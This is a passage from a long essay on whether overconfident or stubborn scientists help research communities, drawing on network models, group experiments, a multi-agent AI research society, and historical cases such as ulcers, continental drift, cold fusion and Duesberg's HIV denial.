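The same researchers, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, later compared strong starting beliefs with four other influences on accuracy: network density, community size, weak ties and adaptive learning methods. Their paper, *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (2025), found that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources. So even when stubbornness improves accuracy, a community should ask whether it could get the same improvement with fewer resources.

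### When resistance to evidence is reasonable

The scientist with an α of 1,000 and a β of 3,000 is 90% sure that the method's success rate is between 24% and 26%. Her flexible colleague's range is 2% to 63%. The methods in Zollman's model succeed about half the time, so the flexible scientist's range contains the true rate, while the stubborn one's is far too low. If the limit on α and β is 4,000, scientists are extremely overprecise, because only about 5% of their 90% ranges contain the true rate.

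A scientist can resist new evidence without being overprecise. Suppose seven scientists had each actually run 4,000 private trials of both methods before the simulation began. Because the methods are similar, each scientist would have about a 46% chance of favouring A, the worse one, and the chance of all seven favouring it would be under 1%. The group would start with varied opinions, and every member would have good reason to revise slowly. But their disagreements would be much smaller than those of Zollman's stubborn scientists and would disappear if they pooled their earlier results, so the group would probably benefit less.

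Evidence about similar methods can also justify a strong starting belief. A doctor who knows that 50 related drugs each worked for about a quarter of patients can be fairly sure that the next one will too. If the drugs' success rates ranged from 5% to 60%, she should be unsure of the next one's rate, however many patients took the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether people with the same evidence can reasonably hold different credences. Kuhn's point that scientists weigh simplicity and scope differently favours the view that they can. Suppose 50% of simple theories succeed and 30% of wide-ranging ones do, and two scientists assess a theory that is both. One judges by simplicity and gives it a 50% chance of success, while the other judges by scope and gives it 30%. Both can be calibrated over their careers, though someone who considered both qualities would predict better.

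The opposing argument is that an outsider who trusted the two scientists equally would settle on about 40%, and neither scientist has an obvious reason to trust herself more than the outsider does. If so, well-calibrated colleagues who talk to each other will come to agree, and a community that wants varied work will need some other source of variety.

### Working on a theory without believing it

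One source of variety is that researchers can pursue a theory without accepting it. The philosopher Larry Laudan called the stage when researchers develop a promising but unconfirmed theory the "context of pursuit". Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* builds on this with an invented entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie agrees that they are probably right, but she works on a newer idea, that the moths use the colours to signal to each other, because hardly anyone else is working on it. She defends this idea in print and sometimes asserts that it is true, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

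Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans her research around it and stays committed to it despite serious objections. She can endorse it only if she doesn't know that it is false and is trying to help the field's inquiry as a whole. Endorsing a theory she considers more likely false than true can be rational, though believing it would not be. Ellie can therefore lower her credence in her theory as fast as the evidence requires but change her research more slowly.

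Kitcher had objected that a scientist who wants true beliefs for herself should work on the theory most likely to be true. Fleisher answers that some reasons for working on a theory concern the search for truth without making that theory more likely, such as the fact that too few people are studying it. Fleisher adds that each field has standards for which reasons count, and that these allow reasons based on the division of labour. The standards are meant to address a critic's possible worry that the view lets in too much, since working near a good sandwich shop could also improve a researcher's thinking, and they exclude reasons of that kind.

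Fleisher's related paper, *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, considers what separates courage from recklessness when someone pursues a theory that the evidence doesn't favour. The chance that the theory is true can't justify the risk by itself. One possible justification comes from Kitcher's arithmetic, in which the tenth researcher adds far more to the group's chance of success by working on B than on A, even though B is less likely to succeed.

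*Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) describes a real physicist who behaved somewhat like the fictional Ellie. From 1907 to 1912, William Henry Bragg argued in a series of articles that X-rays and gamma rays consist of particles, each made of a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought the rays were pulses in the ether, and experiments by Charles Barkla supported that view. In 1910 Bragg wrote privately to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that the particle theory was only the best model available and that he did not want to "press this unduly or be dogmatic about it."

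Both sides turned out to be wrong, but physicists learned from their dispute that the way they produced X-rays affected the rays' energy. Bragg had used high-energy X-rays, which behaved more like particles, and Barkla had used low-energy ones, which behaved more like waves. The letter is weaker evidence about what Bragg believed. He wrote it three years into the campaign, so he may have believed the theory when he started. He could also have called the theory the best available model while thinking it had a decent chance of being true.

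Dang and Bright also argue that journals should not require scientists to believe their own conclusions. Researchers on hard problems know that most past theories in their field failed and that many published findings don't replicate. Those who take this into account will often doubt their own results, so requiring belief would favour people who are ignorant or arrogant. Dang and Bright propose requiring instead that the conclusion be justified by the new study combined with only the literature that the field expects authors to consult.

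This depends on readers knowing the convention. If they mistake her endorsement for a sincere forecast, they may start working on the theory too and recreate the crowding she was trying to relieve. Dang and Bright limit their proposal to scientists writing for other scientists, and say that advice to policy-makers must meet a different standard.

### Keeping two estimates or two theories

A researcher can make her position clearer by giving both her own impression of the arguments and her all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what equally competent people think. She might say that B looks 60% likely to her, but that she lowers her estimate to 25% because most of her colleagues disagree. She can use her impression to guide her research and her all-things-considered view to guide her advice.

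Publishing the first estimate also helps colleagues combine their opinions. Suppose three researchers' own impressions of B are 70%, 30% and 20%, which average 40%. If the second hears the first and announces the midpoint of their views, 50%, the third will calculate an average of 47%. She has unknowingly counted part of the first researcher's opinion twice, the same problem that leads to information cascades.

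A researcher can keep the two estimates separate without believing anything false, though it takes discipline. If she uses the 60% estimate when she asks for money or advises a government, she is overconfident again.

Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a different way of keeping two separate records. For each rival theory, their "pluralist" agents store what they would expect to observe if it were true and, separately, how much they favour it. "Monist" agents have a single set of expectations. In the paper's example of combustion, the phlogiston theory holds that burning releases a substance, so the solid left behind should weigh less, while the oxygen theory holds that burning absorbs one, so the solid should weigh more.

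In one simulation, 16 pluralists first saw 80 rounds of evidence for weight loss and came to favour phlogiston. When the evidence switched to weight gain, they were uncertain for a while and then changed to oxygen. The oxygen theory survived without anyone having to champion it in the meantime.

In another, eight agents observed only the change in weight and eight observed only how much gas the burning took up. Both theories predict the same average gas uptake. When the groups told each other what they expected under each theory, but not which theory they favoured, the weight group favoured oxygen and the gas group favoured phlogiston. When they also shared which theory they favoured, both groups chose oxygen. So agents who followed the same rules could disagree for a long time because they had seen different things.

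These simulations leave out the main danger in Zollman's. The program always gives the agents both theories, so they can't lose one, and they don't choose which experiments to run. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether it helps to keep a theory that looks worse. A scientist may keep an open mind about theory B for decades, but the community will learn little about it unless somebody tests it.

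### Copying something better instead of the best

The clearest case of varied work without overconfidence comes from a model in which people judge every option correctly. *Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) compared two communities of 100 people on a rugged landscape like Boroomand and Smaldino's. The two communities began with the same solutions and contacts as each other. In both, people periodically copied a solution from a contact whose solution was better than their own. People in the first community copied the best of these solutions, while those in the second picked one at random. The rest of the time, and whenever no contact had a better solution, people in both communities tried small changes to their own.

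The first community was ahead early on, but the second finished with better solutions in more than 74% of the settings Wu tried, and in all of them when people didn't copy every round. The first community converged on whatever looked best at the start, while the second explored around several decent solutions before agreeing on one. Having many contacts also made the first community do much worse, but not the second.

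Nobody in Wu's model overrates a solution, disagrees about its score or refuses to improve, whereas groups in Boroomand and Smaldino's model gained variety because people held on to their own solutions. Wu's community also doesn't need an unusual minority, since it did best when everyone followed the random rule. But each person who follows that rule gives up some immediate success by not copying the best. When Wu mixed the two types, those who copied the best did better early on and shared in the later discoveries, so selfish people would be tempted to do the same. Wu suggests that scientists who enjoy trying out odd ideas, or funding for exploratory work, could keep people following the random rule.

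### Whether people can work for years on an idea they doubt

A defender of overconfidence can accept all of these results and reply that simulated people do whatever they are programmed to do. A real scientist pursuing an idea has to raise money for it, recruit students to it and return to it after each failure, perhaps for ten years. This is much easier for someone who gives the idea a 60% chance than for someone who gives it 10%. The overconfident scientist may also work harder and search more carefully, so her false belief could improve her work as well as determine what she works on. On this view, endorsement is possible in principle but too rare for a community to rely on, and most of the people who keep unpopular ideas alive overrate them.

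This is the best argument for overconfidence, and Bragg alone can't refute it. Kitcher's formula shows roughly how much motivation would have to matter. One enthusiast working at full effort on B raises the group's chance of success from 38% to 45%. If a calibrated researcher replaced her and worked at half the effort, the chance would be 41%. Two such researchers would raise it to 44%, almost as high as with the enthusiast. The group would do better with a calibrated researcher on A only if she would work on B at less than about 8% of full effort.

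The formula assumes that even a little effort achieves something. If B needs years of total commitment before it produces any result, half-hearted work on it achieves nothing. And if no calibrated person would join B, the group's whole gain of seven percentage points comes from one person's mistake.

Even then, the mistake helps only because it gets her to work on B and keeps her working on it. A salary might do the same, and a funder can stop paying it when B fails, whereas an overconfident researcher may be the last to accept that B has failed.

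## Experiments with groups of people and of AI agents

Simulated scientists behave as programmed, so researchers have tested whether real people behave the same way. They give groups a puzzle on networked computers and control how much each person sees of the others' work. Most of these experiments vary the links between people without varying their confidence, so they can show whether wider exploration helps a group but not whether overconfidence is a good way to achieve it.

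### Groups searching for the best solution

In an early experiment of this kind, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008, *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*) had people guess numbers and receive a score for each guess, which their neighbours in the network could also see. People in a group tended to settle on one answer even when another was equally good. Networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed little exploration, while networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that rewarded broad exploration.

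A larger effect came from a game about inventing medicines. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) put 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 turns to mix three ingredients into a remedy for a virtual virus. Two of the 56 possible starting mixtures yielded a new ingredient. One began a line of better remedies, A, and the other began a second line, B. A student could advance three steps along either line without the other, but to go further she needed the third ingredient from both.

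In half the groups, each student saw the other five students' remedies after every turn. The other groups started as three separate pairs, and for the first 36 turns each student saw only her partner's remedies. After that, students visited another pair in rotation, for three turns at a time.

None of the 12 fully connected groups found both third-step ingredients, while seven of the 12 divided groups found both and then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they reached their best remedy after an average of only 35 turns. Once a group had made progress on line A, starting again on line B meant accepting lower scores for a while, so nobody did. The divided groups also needed some luck. In three of the five that failed, all three pairs had happened to develop the same line.

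The game strongly favours divided groups, because a group can't get past the third step without exploring both lines. It also makes copying easy. Derex and Boyd point out that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory are more likely to lose skills, so an intermediate level of contact is probably best.

People with relevant training showed a similar pattern. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran eight trials with 180 data scientists, who had 15 rounds to find the best set of variables for a statistical model. One problem, predicting a large company's weekly sales, had 16,384 possible solutions. In each trial, two groups worked on the same problem from the same starting points. Members of one group saw the solutions of four neighbours, while members of the other saw the four best solutions in their whole group.

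After one round, the average solution in the well-connected groups was 69% better than in the sparsely connected ones. By the end, the sparsely connected groups had won all eight trials, and their best solution was on average 20% better. They found the best possible solution in four trials, and the well-connected groups never did.

Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring. Members of sparse groups did better because they explored from more varied starting points. An overconfident researcher would therefore help such a group by working somewhere different, and would add little by experimenting more in the same place as everyone else.

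### A conflicting result

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. They ran 256 experiments on the web, each with a group of 16 people solving a complex problem. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly, although the problem had features that should have favoured slower networks.

The task is part of the explanation. Their participants were looking for the most rewarding spot on a map and, as Derex and Boyd note, could jump from any spot to any other. A group stuck on a low peak could therefore reach a higher one with one lucky guess. In the remedy game, a student who tried the other line had to work through several steps before seeing any benefit. In the data science competition, people could change only one variable at a time unless they copied someone, and if a change made the model worse, the software restored the previous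 one. Sparse networks thus helped most where people couldn't easily leave a mediocre solution on their own.

People also differ from the agents in most simulations. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* attributes Mason and Watts's result to players who kept trying different things even though they were well connected. In a related experiment, players noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. People who can see that an option is crowded can explore an alternative without overestimating it.

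*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), which reports that experiment, also gives a reason not to rely on such behaviour. In networks of 16 people, those in tightly knit clusters gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. If research groups are similar, close colleagues may divide up the fact-finding efficiently but all reach the same interpretation.

Simulations suggest that the best network also depends on how people use the solutions they see. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that sparse networks did better when people copied their most successful contact, and dense ones did better when people copied the most common solution. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) reports that dense networks also do better when people mostly combine their different skills to work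 out new solutions. Someone who refuses to copy can help most in a community that mainly copies its most successful members.

### Following one's own evidence against the crowd

Laboratory experiments on information cascades directly test this refusal to copy others. Players take turns guessing which of two options is correct. Each player has a private clue that is usually right, and sees the earlier players' guesses but not their clues. In theory, players should soon ignore their own clues and copy the earlier guesses.

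Real players are less willing to follow others against their own clues. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Georg Weizsäcker, 2010) combined the data from 13 such experiments. When a player would have done better to follow the others, she usually followed her own clue and gave up a substantial part of her earnings. The average player went against her clue only if the odds that it was wrong were higher than two to one, although any odds above even should have been enough.

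The earlier example of researchers with pilot studies shows how much this can help the group. Each pilot is right 70% of the time, and the third researcher has seen two colleagues choose agenda A. If she copies them, she has a 75% chance of being right. If her own pilot favours B, the odds that it is wrong are only about 1.3 to one, so the average laboratory player would follow it. Someone who always follows her pilot at this point is right 70% of the time, five percentage points less than if she copied. But if the fourth researcher knows about this habit, she can tell from the third researcher's choice what the third pilot found, and her chance of being right rises from 75% to 81%. She gains as much as the third researcher loses, and everyone after her can do at least as well, since they could copy her.

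Players might stick to their own clues because they overrate them or doubt that the others are choosing sensibly. In a later study, *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino, Jehiel and colleagues, 2021), participants stated estimates one after another instead of choosing between two options. Their behaviour fitted a model in which people trust their own information too much relative to other people's, but not one in which people forget that earlier estimates already draw on one another.

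If most people overweight their own evidence, a community may already have plenty of this overconfidence without seeking out unusually overconfident people. Cascades still happen. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite an experiment in which financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own information. They also cite evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did.

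Holding on to private evidence also doesn't help the group if nobody hears about it. *Maintaining Transient Diversity* describes an experiment in which students had to elect the best of several candidates, and some students knew things that the others didn't. They mostly discussed what everyone already knew, so the unshared information didn't change who won. A more confident student might have shared it, but the experiment didn't test that.

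### Experiments that measure overconfidence

Holger Herz, Daniel Schunk and Christian Zehnder (2014) came closer to testing the claim that overconfidence widens exploration. In *How Do Judgmental Overconfidence and Overoptimism Shape Innovative Activity?*, they measured two forms of overconfidence and compared them with how much people innovated in a laboratory task. Over-optimistic people innovated more, while people with "judgmental overconfidence", roughly what Moore and Healy call overprecision, innovated less.

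The second result makes sense if people innovate partly to learn. Someone who is too sure of how good her options are will see little point in testing a new one. Bernardo and Welch's entrepreneurs are also overprecise, but they explore only because they are too sure of private evidence that points away from the herd. Whether overprecision leads to exploration therefore depends on what a person is too sure about. A funder who selected for confidence in general could easily end up with people who explore less.

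Herz, Schunk and Zehnder measured people's existing overconfidence, so another trait that goes with optimism, such as a taste for risk, might explain part of the link. They also studied what individuals did, whereas the claim about research communities is that one person's overconfidence benefits other people.

A direct test would have to make randomly chosen members of a group overconfident and measure what the group discovers. None of the network experiments did this. They support the third step of the argument, that wider exploration can help a group find better solutions, but they do not show whether overconfidence widens exploration.

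This test would be fairly simple to run with the remedy game. Experimenters could tell one student in each fully connected group that line B was far more promising than it was. In other groups, they could give one student accurate information and pay her to work on line B. If both kinds of group discovered the same amount, the benefit would come from the work on B, and the false belief would be unnecessary. If the paid students gave up sooner or searched less carefully, that would be good evidence that people need to believe in an unpopular idea to work on it properly.

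### Groups of AI research agents

Groups of AI agents have a more basic problem with variety, because many agents may run on the same language model and so start with similar beliefs and habits. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. They also cite evidence that models from different families resemble one another. A large group of such agents may therefore explore little more than a small group would.

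Asaria and colleagues propose solving this with institutions copied from human science. Some agents act as principal investigators, who keep their identity and memory between projects and compete for computing time. Each has a set tolerance for risk and one of three roles. "Mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend work that is already succeeding, and "skeptics" try to replicate or refute other agents' results. A human, called the mayor, announces a topic and a budget but doesn't assign work to any agent. Three AI judges then score the proposals separately for method, value and boldness, and the best ones get funding.

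The first deployment had about 10,000 agents, counting the groups that work under the principal investigators. They submitted around 150 proposals, and a few tens became projects. The mayor asked for better ways to do the initial training of language models, without suggesting a technique. The labs converged on building a model up from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch.

An early lab found a small gain but couldn't tell whether it would remain after counting the computing used to train the smaller model. A lab that hadn't taken part in the early work then proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and include that computing. It reported a larger gain, reaching the same quality as training from scratch with about 30% less computing. Several labs that had never exchanged messages also tested the claim and did not all agree. The mayor has since opened a new call to settle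 the question.

This is a good example of agents checking one another's work, but it isn't evidence that mavericks helped. Asaria and colleagues did not vary the share of mavericks, and they have not yet compared their society with agents who work without such institutions or under one central planner. The labs also converged on a single idea, which suggests that assigned roles may not produce much variety, though the mayor encouraged the convergence by basing later calls on the labs' papers. The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge that either bold proposals were rare or this judge was too harsh.

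A maverick in this system is an agent with instructions to take risks. It doesn't need an inflated estimate of its chances, so AI agents might avoid the motivation problem that makes overconfidence look useful in people. Experimenters can measure whether the instructions work well enough by running the same society repeatedly with different proportions of each role.

Making the agents overconfident looks less promising if they all run on one model. In the example of the ten researchers, one person's mistaken faith in agenda B helped the group, but the same mistake by all ten harmed it. Ten copies of one overconfident model would probably all make the same mistake. If models from different families are as alike as the evidence suggests, mixing them might not prevent this shared error.

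## Stubborn scientists who proved right, and those who did not

No experiment has followed people who spend decades on an unpopular idea, so defenders of stubbornness often argue from history. They cite scientists who refused to give up and turned out to be right, and their critics cite others who were wrong. A fair comparison requires the same information about each case: what the evidence supported at the time, how confident the scientist was, whether their persistence led to the later change of view, and whom it harmed.

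### Stomach ulcers

In the nineteenth century, doctors began to suspect that bacteria caused stomach ulcers. *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié* (Berche, 2021) describes a series of sightings that started in 1875, when the German scientist G. Bottcher reported bacteria on the lining of ulcerated stomachs. In 1919 two Japanese researchers, Katsuya Kasai and Rokuzo Kobayashi, transmitted spiral bacteria from cats' stomachs to other animals and showed that an arsenic drug protected rabbits from them. Berche says doctors ignored this work because they had little contact with vets.

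In the usual history, the bacterial explanation competed with the acid explanation until 1954, when the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs. He had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had recommended a silver stain in 1940, in a paper Palmer cited. Berche instead attributes Palmer's result to a delay in examining the samples. According to the usual history, doctors trusted the result and gave up on the bacterial explanation for decades. Zollman used this version to motivate his 2010 model.

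*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examines whether there was still much research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers for Palmer to stop. The researchers searched 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". The search covered only English-language papers in one database, but it suggests that most researchers had dropped the bacterial explanation before Palmer published.

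Doctors had several reasons to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers. Reducing stomach acid helped patients, and from 1943 surgeons could do this by cutting a nerve. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. And the bacterial explanation had an earlier prominent advocate, Edward Rosenow, who argued from about 1915 that bacteria from infected teeth and tonsils caused ulcers, and recommended removing the infected parts surgically. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his results, and his theory had lost credibility by 1940. Rosenow was right that bacteria mattered but wrong about which ones and where they lived, and patients had operations because of his mistake.

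Radomski and colleagues conclude that the ulcer case doesn't show the harm of sharing results too widely, and they doubt historians will easily find a better example. But the case can show the harm of leaving an idea untested. In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, when hardly anyone was doing so.

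John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, took antibiotics for his own bleeding ulcer in 1958 and recovered. He tried various combinations on his patients, patented one in 1961 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper, drug companies turned him down, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee in Athens fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980 without changing the consensus.

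Lykoudis was probably right, but he gave other doctors little reason to believe him. His surviving notes don't record how each patient fared, he ran no controlled trial, and he never identified the bacterium. Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, points out that only hindsight separates him from a quack. Lykoudis did at least propose a test in 1967, in which a state hospital would give 50 patients his treatment and 50 the standard one. He wrote that he would become a laughing stock if his treatment failed, but the authorities refused to run the test.

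Atwood compares him with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes and coffee enemas. Gonzalez also relied on testimonials and pleaded for a trial. Researchers eventually compared his regimen with chemotherapy in patients with pancreatic cancer, who chose their own treatment. Those on chemotherapy lived about three times as long. Someone's willingness to be tested makes it easier to find out whether they are right, but doesn't show that they are.

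Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979, and a young doctor, Barry Marshall, joined him in 1981. They had advantages that Lykoudis lacked, including flexible endoscopes, which made it easy to take samples from living patients. They were also lucky. The bacteria needed more than the usual two days to grow, so attempts to grow them failed until a technician left a dish in the incubator over Easter 1982.

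They then studied 100 people and found the bacteria in all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers. Marshall recognised that this evidence was suggestive but thin. The Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* quotes him asking whether gastroenterologists would accept a revolutionary discovery from "13 patients from Perth". Gastroenterologists also had a treatment that seemed to work, since drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back, which the acid explanation didn't account for well. It was reasonable to be sceptical in 1983, but it would have been unreasonable to refuse to look further.

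In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. This showed that the bacteria could harm a healthy person, but not that they caused ulcers. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes trials that gave stronger evidence. In one that Marshall and Warren helped run, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who didn't. In an Austrian trial in 1993, ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics. An expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

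People often give Marshall as their first example of useful overconfidence, and Thagard writes of his "confidence amounting to brashness." But in *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*, a 2008 Australian Academy of Science interview, he said that if the bacteria had done nothing to him, he would probably have been wrong and would have gone into private practice. If he remembered this accurately, he was bold but not especially stubborn.

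Marshall's persistence probably sped up the change. He moved to the United States to win over doctors there, who, he said, wouldn't try antibiotics even as a last resort before surgery. But other groups had begun their own trials, so the consensus would probably have changed without him, only later. Marshall's experiment made him ill for about two weeks. The delay did far more harm to patients, some of whom had parts of their stomachs removed when antibiotics might have cured them.

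### Continental drift

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and later moved apart. He had good evidence from fossils, rocks and ancient climates, but his account of how they could move was weak. In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes rejects the common view that geologists turned the theory down because it lacked a mechanism. Several of them proposed mechanisms. In Britain, Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents inside the Earth carried the continents, which is close to the modern explanation.

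American geologists were the most hostile to Wegener's theory, partly because they thought a good scientist should compare several hypotheses, whereas Wegener seemed to have picked one and then looked for support. The British critic Philip Lake similarly complained in 1922 that Wegener was "advocating a cause" and was blind to contrary facts, according to INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of reactions from the time. Wegener's apparent certainty may therefore have discouraged people from accepting the theory.

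It is harder to tell how certain Wegener was. NASA Earth Observatory quotes a letter to his future father-in-law, the climatologist Wladimir Köppen, in which he asked why they should hesitate to "toss the old views overboard" if the new view turned out to make sense of the Earth's history. The question sounds very confident, but the "if" leaves open whether the new view would do so.

Wegener died in 1930, long before most geologists accepted continental drift. British geophysicists revived the theory in the 1950s when they found that the magnetism in old rocks pointed in unexpected directions, which suggested that continents had moved. By 1966 researchers had also found magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which showed that it was spreading. The forum post *The Balto Togo theory of scientific development* notes that Wegener neither invented the idea nor gathered the data, but inspired some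 of the people whose data later supported it.

Solomon, in *It Isn't The Thought That Counts*, gives more of the credit to biases across the whole community. Geologists who had worked in the southern hemisphere, where the evidence was most striking, tended to favour drift. Others followed authorities who rejected it. Solomon calls such influences "decision vectors" to avoid implying that they are always bad. Holmes had worked in the southern hemisphere, and drift also fitted his research on radioactive heat. He argued for it in his 1944 textbook, which many of the young British scientists who later developed plate tectonics had grown up with. In Solomon's account, both theories kept supporters because of these biases until better evidence arrived.

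This is a reasonable case for varied opinions, but Holmes didn't need to overrate drift to write his book. Solomon also warns that biases don't automatically spread researchers well among theories. In genetics, most biases favoured the view that genes in the nucleus control the cell, and biologists lost some valuable work on other kinds of inheritance. Oreskes later objected in *The Devil is in the (historical) details* that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has met Solomon's standard for a proper consensus. She also objected that Solomon overlooked how people use dissent as a political tool, as they did to deny that tobacco causes cancer.

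### Katalin Karikó and messenger RNA

The biochemist Katalin Karikó probably did more than Wegener or Lykoudis to prove her own idea right. From around 1990 she tried to use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making proteins, as a medicine. Other researchers had shown that mice injected with messenger RNA would make a protein, so the idea wasn't far-fetched. But messenger RNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation, and most funders thought it impractical. Karikó failed to win grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995.

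She kept going and began working with the immunologist Drew Weissman. In 2005 they reported that replacing one of the RNA's building blocks with a slightly altered version largely prevented the inflammation. The Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines against Covid-19 both used this kind of modification and were about 95% effective in their main trials. CureVac's first vaccine used unmodified RNA and was only about 48% effective, though it also used a lower dose and faced newer variants. Karikó and Weissman won the Nobel Prize in 2023.

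The vaccines also needed fatty particles to carry the RNA into cells, and other people spent many years developing those particles. Karikó had originally hoped to treat conditions such as strokes. Her belief in messenger RNA was right, but its first great success was in a different area. Her persistence cost the public very little money, but it kept her from having a normal academic career. It isn't clear that she was overconfident. She may have judged the odds better than the funders did, or she may have known they were poor and thought the work worth doing anyway.

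### N-rays, gravitational waves and cold fusion

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the University of Nancy, where he worked. He detected it by watching a faint spark or glowing screen, which seemed to brighten when the rays hit it. Many other scientists, most of them French, reported seeing the effect, but leading physicists elsewhere couldn't see it.

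The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In the dark, Wood secretly removed the aluminium prism that Blondlot was using to separate the rays, and Blondlot went on reporting the same measurements. A French journal later proposed that Blondlot try to tell which of two sealed boxes contained a source of N-rays, but he declined, saying the phenomenon was too delicate. He seems to have believed in N-rays for the rest of his life. The damage was mostly limited to his reputation and a few years of other people's work, because anyone with a dark room could check the claim.

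Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, made a more productive error. He built large aluminium cylinders designed to vibrate when a gravitational wave passed through them. Einstein's theory predicted such waves, but few physicists thought anyone could detect them. In 1969 Weber announced that cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago had registered waves at the same moments. If he was right, our galaxy was losing mass at an astonishing rate.

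Other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. Weber also reported matches between his data and those of a group in Rochester, but the two groups' clocks turned out to be set four hours apart, so the matching signals had not been simultaneous. By the mid-1970s most of his colleagues had concluded that he was wrong, but he defended his results until he died in 2000.

Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 with a far more sensitive type of instrument, and some of those who built it credited Weber with founding the field. He may be the best historical example of a mistaken enthusiast helping a community. He got the work started by boldly building the first detectors, and his false claim drew in others who wanted to check it. The 25 years he then spent denying his error contributed much less, so his case is better evidence for overconfidence at the start of a project than for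 stubbornness at the end.

The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons drew in even more people. In March 1989 they told a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Their evidence was that the apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain. Fusion on that scale should also have released enough radiation to kill anyone nearby, but it clearly had not. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment within weeks, and most found nothing unusual.

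Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons kept working on cold fusion for years. Utah provided $5 million, Toyota funded a laboratory in France until 1998, and an explosion in a cold fusion experiment in California killed a researcher in 1992. Overconfidence may not have been the only reason they announced their result, since they feared that a rival at a nearby university would publish first.

In 2015 Google began paying about 30 researchers to re-examine cold fusion. They reported in 2019 that they had found no sign of it but had developed some useful measuring tools. Funders can therefore get an improbable idea tested without relying on people who already believe in it.

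### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was already famous for his work on viruses and cancer when he argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless. He blamed AIDS mainly on recreational drugs and, later, on the medicines used to treat it. Scientists didn't yet fully understand how HIV damaged the immune system, so some of his questions were fair. But people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions were already developing AIDS. By 1996, when combinations of antiviral drugs had begun to cut deaths sharply, his position was very hard to defend, but he kept to it.

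Scientists answered his arguments in detail, and he lost much of his funding. The damage might have ended there if his only audience had been scientists. But in 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, invited him and other doubters to join an advisory panel on AIDS, and the government delayed providing antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard later estimated that more than 330,000 people died between 2000 and 2005 because of the delay.

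Mbeki and his ministers made that decision, and Duesberg was only one of the people who influenced them, but his standing as a scientist made it easier for them to treat the question as open. The people who died had no part in the scientific dispute. Arguments for tolerating stubborn scientists usually assume that colleagues will hear the criticism along with the claim. Politicians and patients may hear only the claim, and may be unable to judge the criticism.

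### Why a list of cases cannot settle the question

Neither list shows whether overconfidence usually helps, because people remember these cases for how they ended. Imagine 1,000 scientists who each support a different unpopular idea. Only 20 of the ideas are true, and proving one takes ten years. Half the scientists persist for ten years and the rest give up early, whether or not their ideas are true. About ten scientists will prove their ideas, and a historian who studied only them would find that every one was stubborn.

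The historian wouldn't see the other 490 who persisted and failed. The stubborn half worked for a total of 5,000 years, or 500 years for each success. If only two of the 1,000 ideas were true, each success would take about 5,000 years of work, but the historian would still find that everyone who succeeded had been stubborn. To judge whether persistence was worthwhile, one needs to know how many people failed, and nobody knows that for real science. Famous failures such as N-rays can't be used to estimate the number, because people remember them for being spectacular.

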